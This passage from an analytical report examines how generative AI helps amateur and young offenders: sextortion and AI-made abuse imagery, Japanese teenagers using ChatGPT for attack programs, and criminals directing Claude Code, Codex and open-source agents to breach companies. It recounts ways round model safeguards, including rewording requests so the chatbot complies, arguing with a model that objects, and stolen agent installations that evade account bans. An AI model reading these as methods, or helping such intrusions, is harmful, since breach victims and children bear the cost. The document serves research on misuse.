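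The sextortion total comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026), which gives a rise of 34 per cent since 2024. The foundation's *‘On-demand premium access’ to children’s suffering as gangs reap profits* gives a rise of 127 per cent, also compared with 2024. The two figures must be based on different counts, so it would be unwise to quote either without saying which count it uses.

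None of these numbers counts victims. Some images show no identifiable child, while one child may appear in hundreds. *Abuse at scale*, by the Global Initiative, a research body on organised crime, cites an estimate that at least 1.2 million children have had their likeness used to make such material. If that is roughly right, the hotlines hear about very few of them. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reports that the charity calls its findings "a partial view" because its analysts can't go behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces. Paid rings and 764-type groups are likely to keep their material in those places.

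The sex of the victims suggests that AI-made abuse images and financial sextortion are still largely separate problems. Girls appear in 97 per cent of the illegal AI-made images that the charity assessed in 2025, whereas boys made 98 per cent of the sextortion reports. If blackmailers were producing most of the fakes, many more boys should appear in them. The comparison is rough, because analysts may never see a fake that a blackmailer sends privately to one boy.

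Some of the people making these images are children themselves. The YJLC expects more young people to be investigated over their use of AI tools, particularly for using "nudify" apps on people they know. These apps alter photographs of clothed people to make them appear naked. Report Remove can't provide a figure for how many of these images classmates made, because its reports come from the child pictured, who may not know who made the image.

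### Grok and the laws on nudify tools

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. They used it publicly, mostly on pictures of women but sometimes on pictures of minors. X first limited the feature to paying customers, then said it would block such edits of real people. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) noted in January that British regulators had opened an investigation into X.

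Nudify apps had existed for years, so Grok added little for determined offenders. It mattered more for people who would never have looked for such an app, because it put the function inside a service they already used and posted the results where others could see them. xAI could also withdraw the feature from everyone at once, which is impossible with open-weight models because people can download, adapt and run them at home. In December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 such adaptations on a single dark-web forum, some built to depict particular children.

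Britain has gone furthest in making the tools illegal. AI-made abuse images of children were already illegal there, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 added offences of possessing a model that can create them and of making intimate deepfakes of adults, with effect from 29 June 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation found in March 2026 that no US federal law explicitly banned such models. US prosecutors can charge someone who makes an AI-made abuse image of a real child, but a district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union was still negotiating its own rules in March 2026, and the foundation's chief executive was calling for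 a complete ban.

It is too early to tell whether any of this works. Children's reports of suspected fakes rose in the first half of 2026, but the new British offences took effect only two days before that period ended. An Australian court passed the first sentence under the federal deepfake law in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that William Yeates did not go to prison, after the judge found "no malicious motive". One lenient sentence is weak evidence about deterrence, which depends more on how likely offenders think they are to get caught.

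British police can enforce a ban on possessing a tool against a teenager in Sunderland, but hardly against a blackmailer in Lagos.

### Who gains more

Fraud rings have the most obvious uses for generative AI. Fabricated images let them threaten people who would never have sent a picture. Nigerian offenders generally speak English and can already deceive Americans without a translator, but a model also lets them deceive people in German or Japanese. Software that keeps up many conversations at once would reduce the labour in each attempt. The rings can profit from these gains because they already have people to receive the payments.

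Members of 764 gain less from these uses of AI. A fabricated picture might help frighten a victim at the start, but the group admires control over a real person, which a fake doesn't prove. Convincing fakes may even make it harder for members to impress one another. Most of an offender's effort goes into winning a victim's trust, then isolating the victim and wearing them down. Chatbots can hold long, intimate conversations, so AI might one day take over some of that work. But members have plenty of time and enjoy doing it themselves, so they have less reason to automate it than someone working for money.

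AI may give the largest relative uplift to people in neither group. A schoolboy who wants to humiliate a classmate has no accomplices and no skill in editing pictures, and he doesn't need a way to collect money. A nudify app lets him make a fake nude of the classmate in a minute, which he couldn't do before. He gains more from AI than the members of 764, who have guides and trainers to learn from.

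It is still unclear how much the rings use fabricated images. Hotlines could do much to clarify this by publishing each year how many of the children who reported blackmail had never sent anyone a picture.

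## Japanese teenagers who wrote attack software with ChatGPT

British and American officials have said little about whether young hackers used AI, but police in Tokyo have said in three cases that minors used ChatGPT to work on the program behind an attack. In two of those cases, police also described how well the suspects could already code.

### Rakuten Mobile

The Japan Times (2025) reported in February that Tokyo police had arrested three boys, aged 14, 15 and 16, for taking out phone contracts in other people's names with the carrier Rakuten Mobile. They lived in Tokyo, Shiga and Gifu respectively. They had met through online games, according to *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025), a Japan News commentary reprinted by The Star.

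The boys bought stolen IDs and passwords from someone they knew on Telegram. Police found about 3.3 billion ID and password pairs on their computers, many times the population of Japan, so most of them can't have belonged to Rakuten customers. The boys' program logged in to Rakuten accounts and ordered extra phone lines. Rakuten allowed each customer up to 15 lines and asked for no identity documents after the first.

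Police believe the boys obtained at least 2,500 lines in about six months from December 2023 and sold them for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million (about $50,000). They spent the money on online gambling and game consoles. One of them told investigators that they had picked Rakuten for its lax identity checks and wanted to attract attention with a sophisticated crime.

Accounts of ChatGPT's role differ. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), which cites Japanese media, says the boys developed the program with it. Townsend's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*, which draws on the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, describes a home-made program that the boys used ChatGPT to speed up. Police sources told The Japan Times that the 16-year-old led the programming. None of these outlets explains how he learned to code, so he may have been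 a novice who relied heavily on ChatGPT or a capable programmer who used it to save some time.

Rakuten Mobile's regulator, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reprimanded the company in *Administrative Guidance for Rakuten Mobile, Inc* (2025) for waiting until June 2025 to report a leak it had known about since February. In its full letter to the company, the ministry wrote that a group of minors had obtained logins for at least 7,002 lines, belonging to 4,609 customers. Anyone with a working login could also see whom the customer had called and texted. The letter covers November 2023 to February 2025, a longer period than the police gave, so its figures may include other offenders. In the letter, the ministry attributed the fraud to Rakuten's rule on extra lines and did not mention AI.

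Other people committed the same fraud, apparently without a chatbot. *Tokyo Police Arrest Teen Site Operator and Student*, Particle.news' summary of other outlets' reporting, describes a website that a 19-year-old ran from June to November 2024. Customers paid in cryptocurrency for Rakuten lines opened with stolen logins, so from mid-2024 someone who wanted to commit this fraud could pay for it. Police estimate that offenders obtained about 1,000 lines this way. The summary doesn't mention AI.

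Teenagers could also get the software from a friend. The three boys passed their program to another teenager, who used it to gain unauthorised access himself and spent the proceeds on a group that defamed people online.

### Kaikatsu Club

The main suspect in the Kaikatsu Club case was a skilled programmer before he used ChatGPT. On 4 December 2025, Tokyo police served an arrest warrant on the 17-year-old, a high-school student from Osaka, over a January 2025 cyberattack on the company that runs the internet café chain. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he began programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition.

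Police say he used ChatGPT to create a program that sent repeated commands to the server behind the chain's app over three days and copied about 7.25 million membership records. Even if the program ran day and night, that is about 28 records a second, too fast to do by hand. Police believe he also used ChatGPT to modify the program, and worded his requests so that the chatbot would answer them.

The company had to suspend some of the app's functions. It later said that names, addresses and other details of about 7.29 million members might have leaked, but police had not confirmed any misuse by the time of the arrest.

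The boy admitted the charges and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. He had announced the attack on social media beforehand and reported its success live. A month before his arrest for the attack, police had arrested him for allegedly buying Pokémon cards with someone else's credit card. The Hacker News' *2026: The Year of AI-Assisted Attacks* probably confuses the two arrests when it says he carried out the attack to buy such cards.

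He seems to have had help. According to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*, someone shared the program in a group chat. Police arrested an 18-year-old company employee from Tokyo in July 2026, it reports, and he denies some of the allegations. The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026) adds that he was 16 at the time of the attack. He, too, had taught himself to program in elementary school, and he once came third in a cybersecurity competition. Police think others may have taken part, including a boy then in the sixth grade (age 11 or 12). The published accounts don't explain how the chat members first met.

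### Bandai Channel

On the evening of 4 November 2025, someone cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, in less than four hours. The operator tried to block the attacker, who kept going by changing IP address about 30 times, so it had to suspend the service briefly. The operator reported the attack to the police that month, and they traced it through communication records, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026).

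In July 2026 police arrested a 15-year-old from Tokorozawa, near Tokyo. They had already arrested him in June over other computer crimes. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he started programming in about the fourth grade and found the weakness himself by studying the streaming service's data traffic. No report mentions an accomplice. He also obtained email addresses and usernames, but Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* says police have found no misuse of them.

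Automaton's headline also refers to "ChatGPT-generated malware", and The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* describes a program the teenager developed using ChatGPT to automate the attacks. ChatGPT had a smaller role in his own account, as reported by The Asahi Shimbun. "I created the source code for the withdrawal process myself," he said. He said it ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT and finished the program in a different programming language.

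He said he had no grudge against the company and did it because there were many accounts he could log into. He had nothing to sell and made no demand, so he failed if success is measured by profit, much as Flowers and Jubair did with Transport for London.

### What they could have done without ChatGPT

No court has publicly tested any of these accounts. The Ministry of Justice's guide to juvenile law, *少年法の仕組み*, explains that all cases against people under 20 in Japan go to a family court. The court can send the young person to a juvenile training school, order supervision in the community, take no action, or return the case to prosecutors for an ordinary criminal trial. In July 2026 the family court was still hearing the Osaka boy's case. Outcomes in the Rakuten and Bandai cases do not appear to be public. If the sixth-grader did take part, he was too young for his actions to count as a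 crime. The Courts of Japan put the minimum age at 14, though a family court can refer younger children to the child-welfare authorities.

The evidence about ChatGPT comes from police briefings and the suspects' statements, and both could be slanted. Police might overstate the chatbot's role because it makes an arrest more newsworthy, while a boy who is proud of his programming has a reason to play down the help he got. Chat logs would show who wrote what, but police have not published any.

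Even so, the Bandai suspect would very probably have managed without ChatGPT. He had found the weakness and had a working program before he asked for help. A ready-made script would have been little use to him, because the flaw was specific to one company's system, but he didn't need one. ChatGPT helped him make his program faster. The program cancelled about 200 accounts a minute while the company was trying to shut him out. If his first version had been ten times slower (an invented figure), he would have cancelled fewer than 5,000 in the same time. That is real uplift, with a noticeable effect on thousands of customers, but it went to someone who already knew how to carry out the attack.

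The Osaka boy could probably also have written his program unaided, given his record in competitions, although it might have taken him longer. The Rakuten case is harder to judge without knowing more about the 16-year-old. The website selling the same fraud opened about six months after the boys started, so they could not have used it at first. But they relied most on stolen passwords, which they bought, and on Rakuten's lax checks.

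The two Kaikatsu suspects and the Bandai suspect are amateurs with some experience. Calling them "teenagers who hacked with ChatGPT" makes the model's contribution sound much larger than it probably was. A professional programmer working for an organised group could save time in the same way, so these cases are weak evidence that AI helped amateurs more.

A better example of a novice is a man from Kawasaki, whom Tokyo police arrested in May 2024 in Japan's first case of this kind. Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024) says he had no background in IT. In March 2023 he used several AI services to produce code that would encrypt files and display a demand for cryptocurrency, because he wanted to make money easily. He received a three-year sentence, suspended for four years. He probably couldn't have written the program without ChatGPT and similar tools, but his offence was creating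 it, and he would still have needed to get into a victim's network and collect the money. Trend Micro, which sells security software, calls the case symbolic, and it provides little evidence about profitable crime.

Police also learn about only some of the people who try this. The Rakuten boys boasted online, the Osaka boy announced his attack in advance, and police came across him while investigating another group of minors. The known cases probably exclude more discreet offenders, as well as novices who asked a chatbot for an attack program and couldn't get it to work. But if many novices had succeeded, at least a few would probably be among those arrested. The known backgrounds tentatively suggest that until late 2025 chatbots were most useful to teenagers who could already code. Adults with little training have since handed much more of the work to AI agents.

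Most teenage hacking in Japan may not need special software, since a friend can guess a password without ChatGPT. Nationally, 72 of the suspects in unauthorised-access cases in 2024, or 27.8 per cent, were aged 14 to 19, and 17 of them were still in junior high school. The Miyagi Prefectural Police's leaflet *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025) reproduces these figures and adds that many offenders take advantage of weak or carelessly kept passwords.

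AI may help novices more indirectly than directly. In both the Rakuten and the Kaikatsu cases, other young people obtained a program that one boy had developed, and someone who receives a working program doesn't have to write or even understand it. If a chatbot lets the one good programmer in a chat group finish in a weekend what used to take a month, everyone in the group gains. Skilled members of such groups shared their tools long before AI, so only tools that wouldn't otherwise exist, or would have arrived later, count as uplift. A test that gives a chatbot to one novice working alone would miss this effect.

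### Tokuryu

Since 2023 Japan's National Police Agency has used a separate category, "anonymous and fluid" crime groups (*tokuryu*), for a different kind of loose network. Their organisers hide behind aliases on messaging apps and recruit strangers through social media for single jobs, such as collecting cash from a fraud victim or robbing a house. The Japanese press calls this work "dark part-time jobs". In the best-known case, men held in an immigration detention centre in the Philippines directed robberies in Japan by phone. When police catch the recruits, who often don't know who hired them, the organisers can find others.

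Tokuryu have features of both amateur networks and organised crime. The recruits are often young, inexperienced and strangers to one another, but the organisers stay the same from one job to the next, divide up the work and keep much of the money. The Rakuten and Kaikatsu suspects, by contrast, found one another through games or chats and seem to have acted on their own initiative. The published police statements don't describe them as tokuryu, although the Japan News commentary mentions the Rakuten case and dark part-time jobs together as examples of young strangers meeting online and committing crimes.

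The teenagers and phone fraudsters may still do business with each other. Phone fraudsters need lines that police can't trace to them, and the Rakuten boys sold lines in other people's names to buyers on Telegram. Nobody has said publicly who used those lines. The government treats the problems as related. In spring 2025, a working group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications discussed identity checks for mobile phones together with dark part-time jobs and phone fraud. In summer 2026, the ministry was working out detailed rules under a revised law on the misuse of mobile phones.

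In their statements on these cases, the police don't address how tokuryu use AI, and outsiders can rarely find out. During the surge in reported breaches in autumn 2026, an expert told ITmedia NEWS (2026) that nobody could confirm from outside whether attackers had used AI in a particular incident, though it would be strange to assume they hadn't.

If tokuryu organisers do adopt AI, it could help them rely less on recruits, who get caught and may keep messages that lead back to the organisers. That benefit would matter little to the teenage programmers. Software could make the fraudulent calls in place of some recruits, but it could not replace those who collect cash at victims' doors.

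## Lone novices who let AI agents do the hacking

The Japanese teenagers asked a chatbot to help with programs that they then ran themselves. An AI agent does more of the work by running software itself over many steps, so the user can set a goal and return hours later to see the result. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and test software. An agent that can run a command, read the output and try something else can also break into computers.

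In an early case that Anthropic described in August 2025, an extortionist used Claude Code to scan thousands of corporate gateways for remote workers, keep track of stolen passwords and work out how best to pressure victims. The attacks reached at least 17 organisations, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The extortionist gave the agent access details for corporate networks, so it did not have to find every way in by itself. Anthropic also described in the report someone selling ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 who apparently could not have written the core of the software without Claude.

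In three cases from 2026, AI agents did most of the hacking. The offenders needed little effort, but only one of them was probably a novice. News reports treated all three cases as signs that hacking now takes little skill or little effort.

### More than 1,000 sessions from one server

An intruder took over a server belonging to a friend of the security researchers at OALABS and used it to attack companies. The owner copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. Because the intruder had installed his AI agents on the server, the folder held complete records of what he typed, which programs the agents ran and the reasoning the models wrote out. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, draws on more than 1,000 recorded sessions and documents break-ins at at least 14 companies. The intruder used Claude Code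 for most of the work and Codex for a little of it.

The man typed very little. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* gives the example "recon this", an instruction to find out what the agent can about a target. HEAL Security adds that he supplied the targets' addresses. He and the agents divided the work roughly as follows.

| Task | The man | The agents |
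|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Supplied addresses and search terms | Worked out what each target had exposed to the internet |
| Getting in | Told the agent to get access | Looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and ran it |
| Taking data | Left most decisions to the agent | Collected passwords and files and wrote up the results |
| Extorting or selling | Asked what the data was worth | Estimated prices and suggested ways to profit |
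| Cashing out | Nothing confirmed | Nothing confirmed |

The agents therefore carried out almost all of the first stage of the crime and drew up plans for the second. After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report that included an estimate of the stolen data's value in dollars. One document, titled "Goldmine", ranked the victims by how much money they might bring in.

The man stole the agents he used. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation to another machine two weeks later. The man kept more stolen installations in archives, so he apparently did this regularly. The thefts saved him the cost of the service and hid him behind other people's accounts, which is a problem for any AI developer that relies on banning accounts.

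Safeguards mostly failed to stop him. Claude logged nine policy violations and Codex one, most of them when he asked how to make money from the data. The agents often detected then that the request didn't fit the legitimate work he claimed to be doing.

Nothing in the coding agent's logs confirms that he earned anything, but a ransom negotiation or a sale would probably have taken place in a messaging app and left no trace there. He would have struggled to keep any money he made, because he had exposed details that could identify him. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education, and later revealed his home internet address while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

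OALABS infers from his vague prompts that he had little skill, and writes that the agent supplied much of the technical execution he "appeared to lack". This is probably right. A patient beginner could have downloaded free scanning software, but would then have had to understand its results and find an attack that worked on each target. The agents did both for him, so they probably helped him a lot at the first stage. The logs contain about 70 sessions for every company breached, which suggests that he also needed persistence. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, which were at least a generation old when OALABS published.

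### Seven arrests in Seoul

On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from some 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities, golf courses and private tutoring schools. The police said it was the first time they had caught suspects in a large South Korean hacking case involving generative AI.

The ring demanded 360 million won (about $272,000), according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). 박 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* that only one of the 38 companies the ring threatened paid, and that it paid 300,000 won (about $230).

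The alleged ringleader, aged 32, was not a novice, although he had never studied IT. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, writes that he took a degree in arts and sports and told investigators he had learned to hack from YouTube videos and blogs. But he also worked for a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out the mock attacks that businesses pay for to find their own weaknesses, which is nearly the same work as the hacking he is accused of.

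His case allows a comparison of his hacking before and after AI. He started in September 2025 with ordinary scanning software that he operated by hand, and adopted AI only at the end of August 2026. Police say he then broke into 60 organisations in 44 days, using a coding agent and Artex, an open-source program from China that carries out test intrusions by itself. That leaves about 30 organisations for the previous 12 months, so his rate rose from two or three break-ins a month to about 40.

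Few cases let us compare the same offender with and without AI so directly, but the sixteen-fold increase may not come entirely from AI making him more capable. 박 reports that the offender attacked indiscriminately once he had the agents, so he may have been breaking into easier and less valuable targets. Police may also know less about his earlier break-ins. On the other hand, they were arresting his accomplices from July onwards, which should have slowed him down if he depended on them.

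The agents did not solve his problem at the second stage, which was getting paid. His demands averaged about $7,000, a modest sum for a company with customers' records to protect, but 37 of the 38 companies refused. It is unclear how many of those demands came after he adopted AI. About 75 of the victims had not reported a breach when police announced the case. His failure to get paid did not help the people whose records he took. A funeral-services company alone lost 1.22 million records, and some of the tutoring schools' files contained sensitive information about children.

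Seoul police concluded from the case that large-scale hacking no longer requires a professional organisation and that AI is lowering the barriers to cybercrime. The evidence supports the first conclusion much better. In the final weeks, one experienced man apparently did work that would previously have taken a team, although he still had partners, including someone in their twenties who gave instructions over Telegram. He is a weaker example of the second because the barriers had been low for him since 2019, when an employer began paying him to practise hacking.

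### A hundred websites for about $5,000

Also in October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the web for copies of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents as they work towards a goal. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) reports that some copies required a login, but more than 20 that were open to anyone appeared to belong to offenders. Their control panels listed the targets, the instructions and the agents' findings so far. Fourteen of these copies seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operator or group and together contained more than 1,100 attack projects.

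Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the same operator. In about three weeks from 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and got into more than 100. Fagerland put the cost of the AI at roughly $5,000, about $50 for each successful break-in or $4 for each attempt. A successful attack typically took 23 hours, so the successes alone add up to more than four agents working day and night for three weeks, which is more than one person could have done by hand.

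The break-ins varied in value. Reuters matched some of them to large companies such as the farm-equipment maker Deere, but could not establish how much data the operator took. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product-support information. Fagerland thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems to profit later, which would mean the operator had completed only the first stage of that plan.

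This operator was probably at least moderately skilled, though it is unclear whether they could have broken into the sites without AI. Although the instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters and the agents did the rest, they set out the operator's preferred methods, which requires some knowledge of the choices. Fagerland's report also shows that the operator had automated the supply of targets. A typical task covered shops in four countries within a set range of visitor numbers, and software had already checked that each shop accepted orders. An AI agent may have written that software too, but somebody had to know that it would be useful.

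Fagerland was struck by how the agents got into one large company through a forgotten control panel after hours of trial and error. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters of the agents' technique, using a dismissive term for people who run attack tools they don't understand. A person who doesn't understand an attack can now use such agents to produce one that looks expert, so investigators can no longer judge an offender's skill from the quality of the attack.

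Short instructions are an equally poor guide to skill. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes another user of Cairn. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, suspects this operator or small team of gathering intelligence for China. They gained access or took data at 10 of 19 organisations, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. Experts who trust an agent type as little as beginners do. This weakens OALABS's inference that the man in Addis Ababa is inexperienced, although his carelessness with his own name also points to inexperience.

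### What recovered prompts show about skill

The questions an offender asks along the way are better evidence. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, has collected logs that offenders accidentally left exposed, some from users of Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August that the study showed hackers of every skill level at work, mostly using closed models, which run on their developers' servers.

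Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* concludes that an offender's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. One novice, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, wanted software to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The novice's questions showed little understanding of the program the model was writing. The model delivered a basic version, but when it later began to object, the novice had to keep arguing with it to get faults fixed, because nobody else involved could fix them.

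Another novice knew a lot about sending bulk email but little about programming, and told the AI "u do it", leaving it to build a system for testing tens of millions of old addresses. Throughout the logs, the system failed to sign its messages properly, and Gmail began to limit them. Much of the AI's work was repairing faults that its earlier changes had caused.

Talos also describes a French-speaking offender who was competent at running attacks but weaker at writing software. This person used AI to build a system that searched vulnerable websites for passwords and access keys. One of its folders contained more than 3,000 stolen source files. Some of the system's features did not work as described, but it still collected far more than the other two did, probably because its operator could tell which parts mattered.

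In the last two cases, someone who already had one skill used AI to supply a related one. The bulk emailer needed a programmer, and the French speaker needed a better programmer. Members of the Com who can talk their way past a help desk but can't navigate a company's network are in a similar position. If Talos is right, they would gain more from an agent than a complete beginner would, because they can already do part of the job and can judge whether the rest is working.

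Anthropic reached a different conclusion after studying 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk offenders now differ from low-risk ones in "orchestration" (roughly, how well they organise and direct their agents) rather than technical skill. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic went further in its September 2026 threat report, saying that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once held over lone criminals.

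The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Organising agents is a skill, and the Seoul ringleader and the website operator both had it. Talos also looks closely at the quality of the tools people built. Unlike a tool, a break-in has to work only once, and an agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded. That may explain why the man in Addis Ababa got into 14 companies while the novice with the televisions struggled with a single program.

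Some attacks still depended on the hacker's technical skill. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who had an agent search for vulnerable targets and start attacks without supervision. The damage the researchers could confirm came from the attacks the hacker carried out by hand.

None of this shows how common cases like the one in Addis Ababa are. Talos chose its examples to cover the range of what it found, so their mix doesn't indicate the proportion of each kind of case. The man in Addis Ababa got much further than the clearest novice among those examples, which suggests that he was near the upper end of what beginners could manage in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's published cases aren't representative either. In a story carried by WDBO, the company said that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found.

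### Who leaves logs behind

Most of this evidence exists because offenders made mistakes. The man in Addis Ababa kept his agents on a stolen server, and the website operator left 14 panels open. More careful offenders are much harder to study, and skilled offenders are probably somewhat more careful.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could mislead researchers. Suppose 100 skilled offenders and 20 novices use agents, and a tenth of the skilled offenders and half of the novices leave their logs exposed. Researchers would find ten of each and might conclude that half of the offenders using agents were novices, when the true share was one in six.

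Skilled hackers are careless too, so the distortion may be smaller than it seems. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and assumed that state-sponsored hackers knew how to secure theirs. But on the day he published, VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* described an operator linked to China who had run 66 AI-driven operations from one exposed server and reached 48 systems. AI sessions have also provided leads in a series of attacks on South Korean banks that involved Artex, the program used in the Seoul case. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike could name the models the attacker had used in separate Claude Code sessions. Police were still trying to find out whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

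As in Japan, novices who fail completely are easy to miss. Reports that begin with a breach can't include them, though collections of prompts like Talos's can. The known cases therefore make agents look more reliable for beginners than they probably are.

The way cases come to light could make the profits look too low. An offender who quietly sold access to a shop's payment system and then wiped the server would not appear in any of these reports. AI developers can fill part of this gap by examining how people use their services, even when offenders secure their own servers well, but they can't examine the use of an open-weight model that an offender runs on private hardware.

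Police found the Seoul ringleader without the help of an exposed server. After one victim filed a complaint in June 2026, officers arrested five accomplices between July and September, then the person giving instructions over Telegram in early October. They identified the ringleader by analysing records of the hacking and arrested him on 15 October. Police have fewer people to question when a hacker uses AI agents instead of accomplices, and victims have less reason to notice the hacking if they receive no demands. If more offenders work this way, a growing share of those caught will be people who still rely on others.

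## Better-organised crews using the same tools

Some young offenders have built crews that run more like businesses, rather than relying on AI agents alone. In 2026, police arrested the alleged leaders of two such crews within about five weeks of each other. One was 21 and the other was 16.

### KillSec

KillSec, a ransomware group that appeared in 2024, broke into organisations' systems, often through badly secured cloud storage, copied their files and threatened to publish them. It also rented its tools to others. The security company Halcyon described this service as one of the cheapest of its kind and usable by criminals with limited technical skills (cited in Reddick, 2026, *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*). A novice could therefore rent the tools they needed from KillSec without using a chatbot.

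Spanish police arrested the alleged leader of the KillSec ransomware group, a 16-year-old Romanian, in Alicante. Investigators believe that others had separate jobs, and have identified a negotiator, an affiliate and a suspected developer who turned 18 in August 2026. *Erfolg für deutsche Ermittler* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that the affiliate paid for access to the attacks. *16-year-old boy arrested for masterminding KillSec ransomware group* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that American prosecutors have charged a Dutchman as an alleged member. No court has convicted any of them.

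Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, attributes almost 1,000 attacks to KillSec in *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*. Europol, the EU police agency, is more cautious. It suspects the group of about 1,000 attacks and has so far identified about 500 as successful, according to Lacsina's *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old*. If KillSec was active from January 2024, that is about 30 attacks a month, half of them successful. The successful attacks alone were about five times as frequent as the intrusions alleged against Thalha Jubair and his associates, but the comparison is loose because KillSec's total probably includes attacks by its customers.

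KillSec made money, but nobody has said how much. *16-year-old suspected leader of KillSec ransomware group arrested* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Eurojust as saying that the group received "substantial ransom payments" in some cases. When victims refused to pay, the group released their files as free downloads, which earned nothing directly but made its next threat more believable. Investigators are still tracing the proceeds.

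They also found that KillSec used AI to help build and maintain its infrastructure and to identify potential victims. The public accounts leave out which models it used, when it started using them and how much of the work they did. KillSec began in 2024 and may have run for a year or more before AI made much difference to it.

The AI finding also complicates a remark by Daniel Wilcock, an analyst at the company Talion, who told Woollacott that the children involved "clearly possess expert technical skills". He may be right, but if a model built much of the infrastructure, the infrastructure's quality is weaker evidence of the skill of the people who ran it.

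### TeamPCP

TeamPCP carried out supply-chain attacks, in which offenders tamper with software that other organisations then install. The group stole software developers' logins, published malicious versions of their tools and collected more logins from whoever installed them. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) calls this the longest-running spree of such attacks. The spree began in late 2025, and Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026.

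According to police figures in Information Age's *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate* (2026), the malicious code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and the group stole over 500,000 credentials. Police estimate the damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The security company CloudSEK gives a higher figure for the reach, finding that a single attack in March 2026 gathered secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

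TeamPCP recruited openly. In May 2026, after the code of its self-spreading program appeared online, the group offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used that code for the largest attack, measured by downloads of the software the entrant had tampered with. According to the security company Dataminr, TeamPCP dismissed the prize as "just like participation trophy", described the contest as a way to find recruits, and said it would buy any useful access that entrants obtained.

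Newcomers to the Com usually need someone to vouch for them, but strangers in this contest were judged by their results. A beginner who got good results with an AI agent could have competed without knowing anyone.

Observers disagree about how organised TeamPCP was. The Australian Federal Police called it "highly organised". Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Krebs on Security that it was "not a structured criminal crew with a single operator" and described a community of skilled peers around one central figure. Krebs on Security identifies that figure as a security researcher who set up a chat server where members of several crews talked every day. An FBI official, however, called the arrested 21-year-old, Ruben Thomson, the alleged leader. The police and Larsen may be describing different things, since loosely connected people can still run a well-organised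 operation. Police also have a reason to stress organisation, because it makes the arrests look more important.

American prosecutors allege that Thomson and others extorted ransoms in return for promises not to leak data. Australian police say the two men received an undetermined amount of cryptocurrency, and have charged the younger man with dealing with the proceeds of crime. The group had enough money to pay for prizes and access.

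The published allegations against TeamPCP concern malicious code and stolen credentials, and do not establish whether the group wrote any of the code with AI. The group did target AI software. The attack that CloudSEK studied used LiteLLM, a free program that connects a company's software to more than 100 language models. A program that copies itself can reach thousands of organisations without any AI, so the scale of TeamPCP's attacks is not evidence that AI made the group more capable.

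### Young but organised

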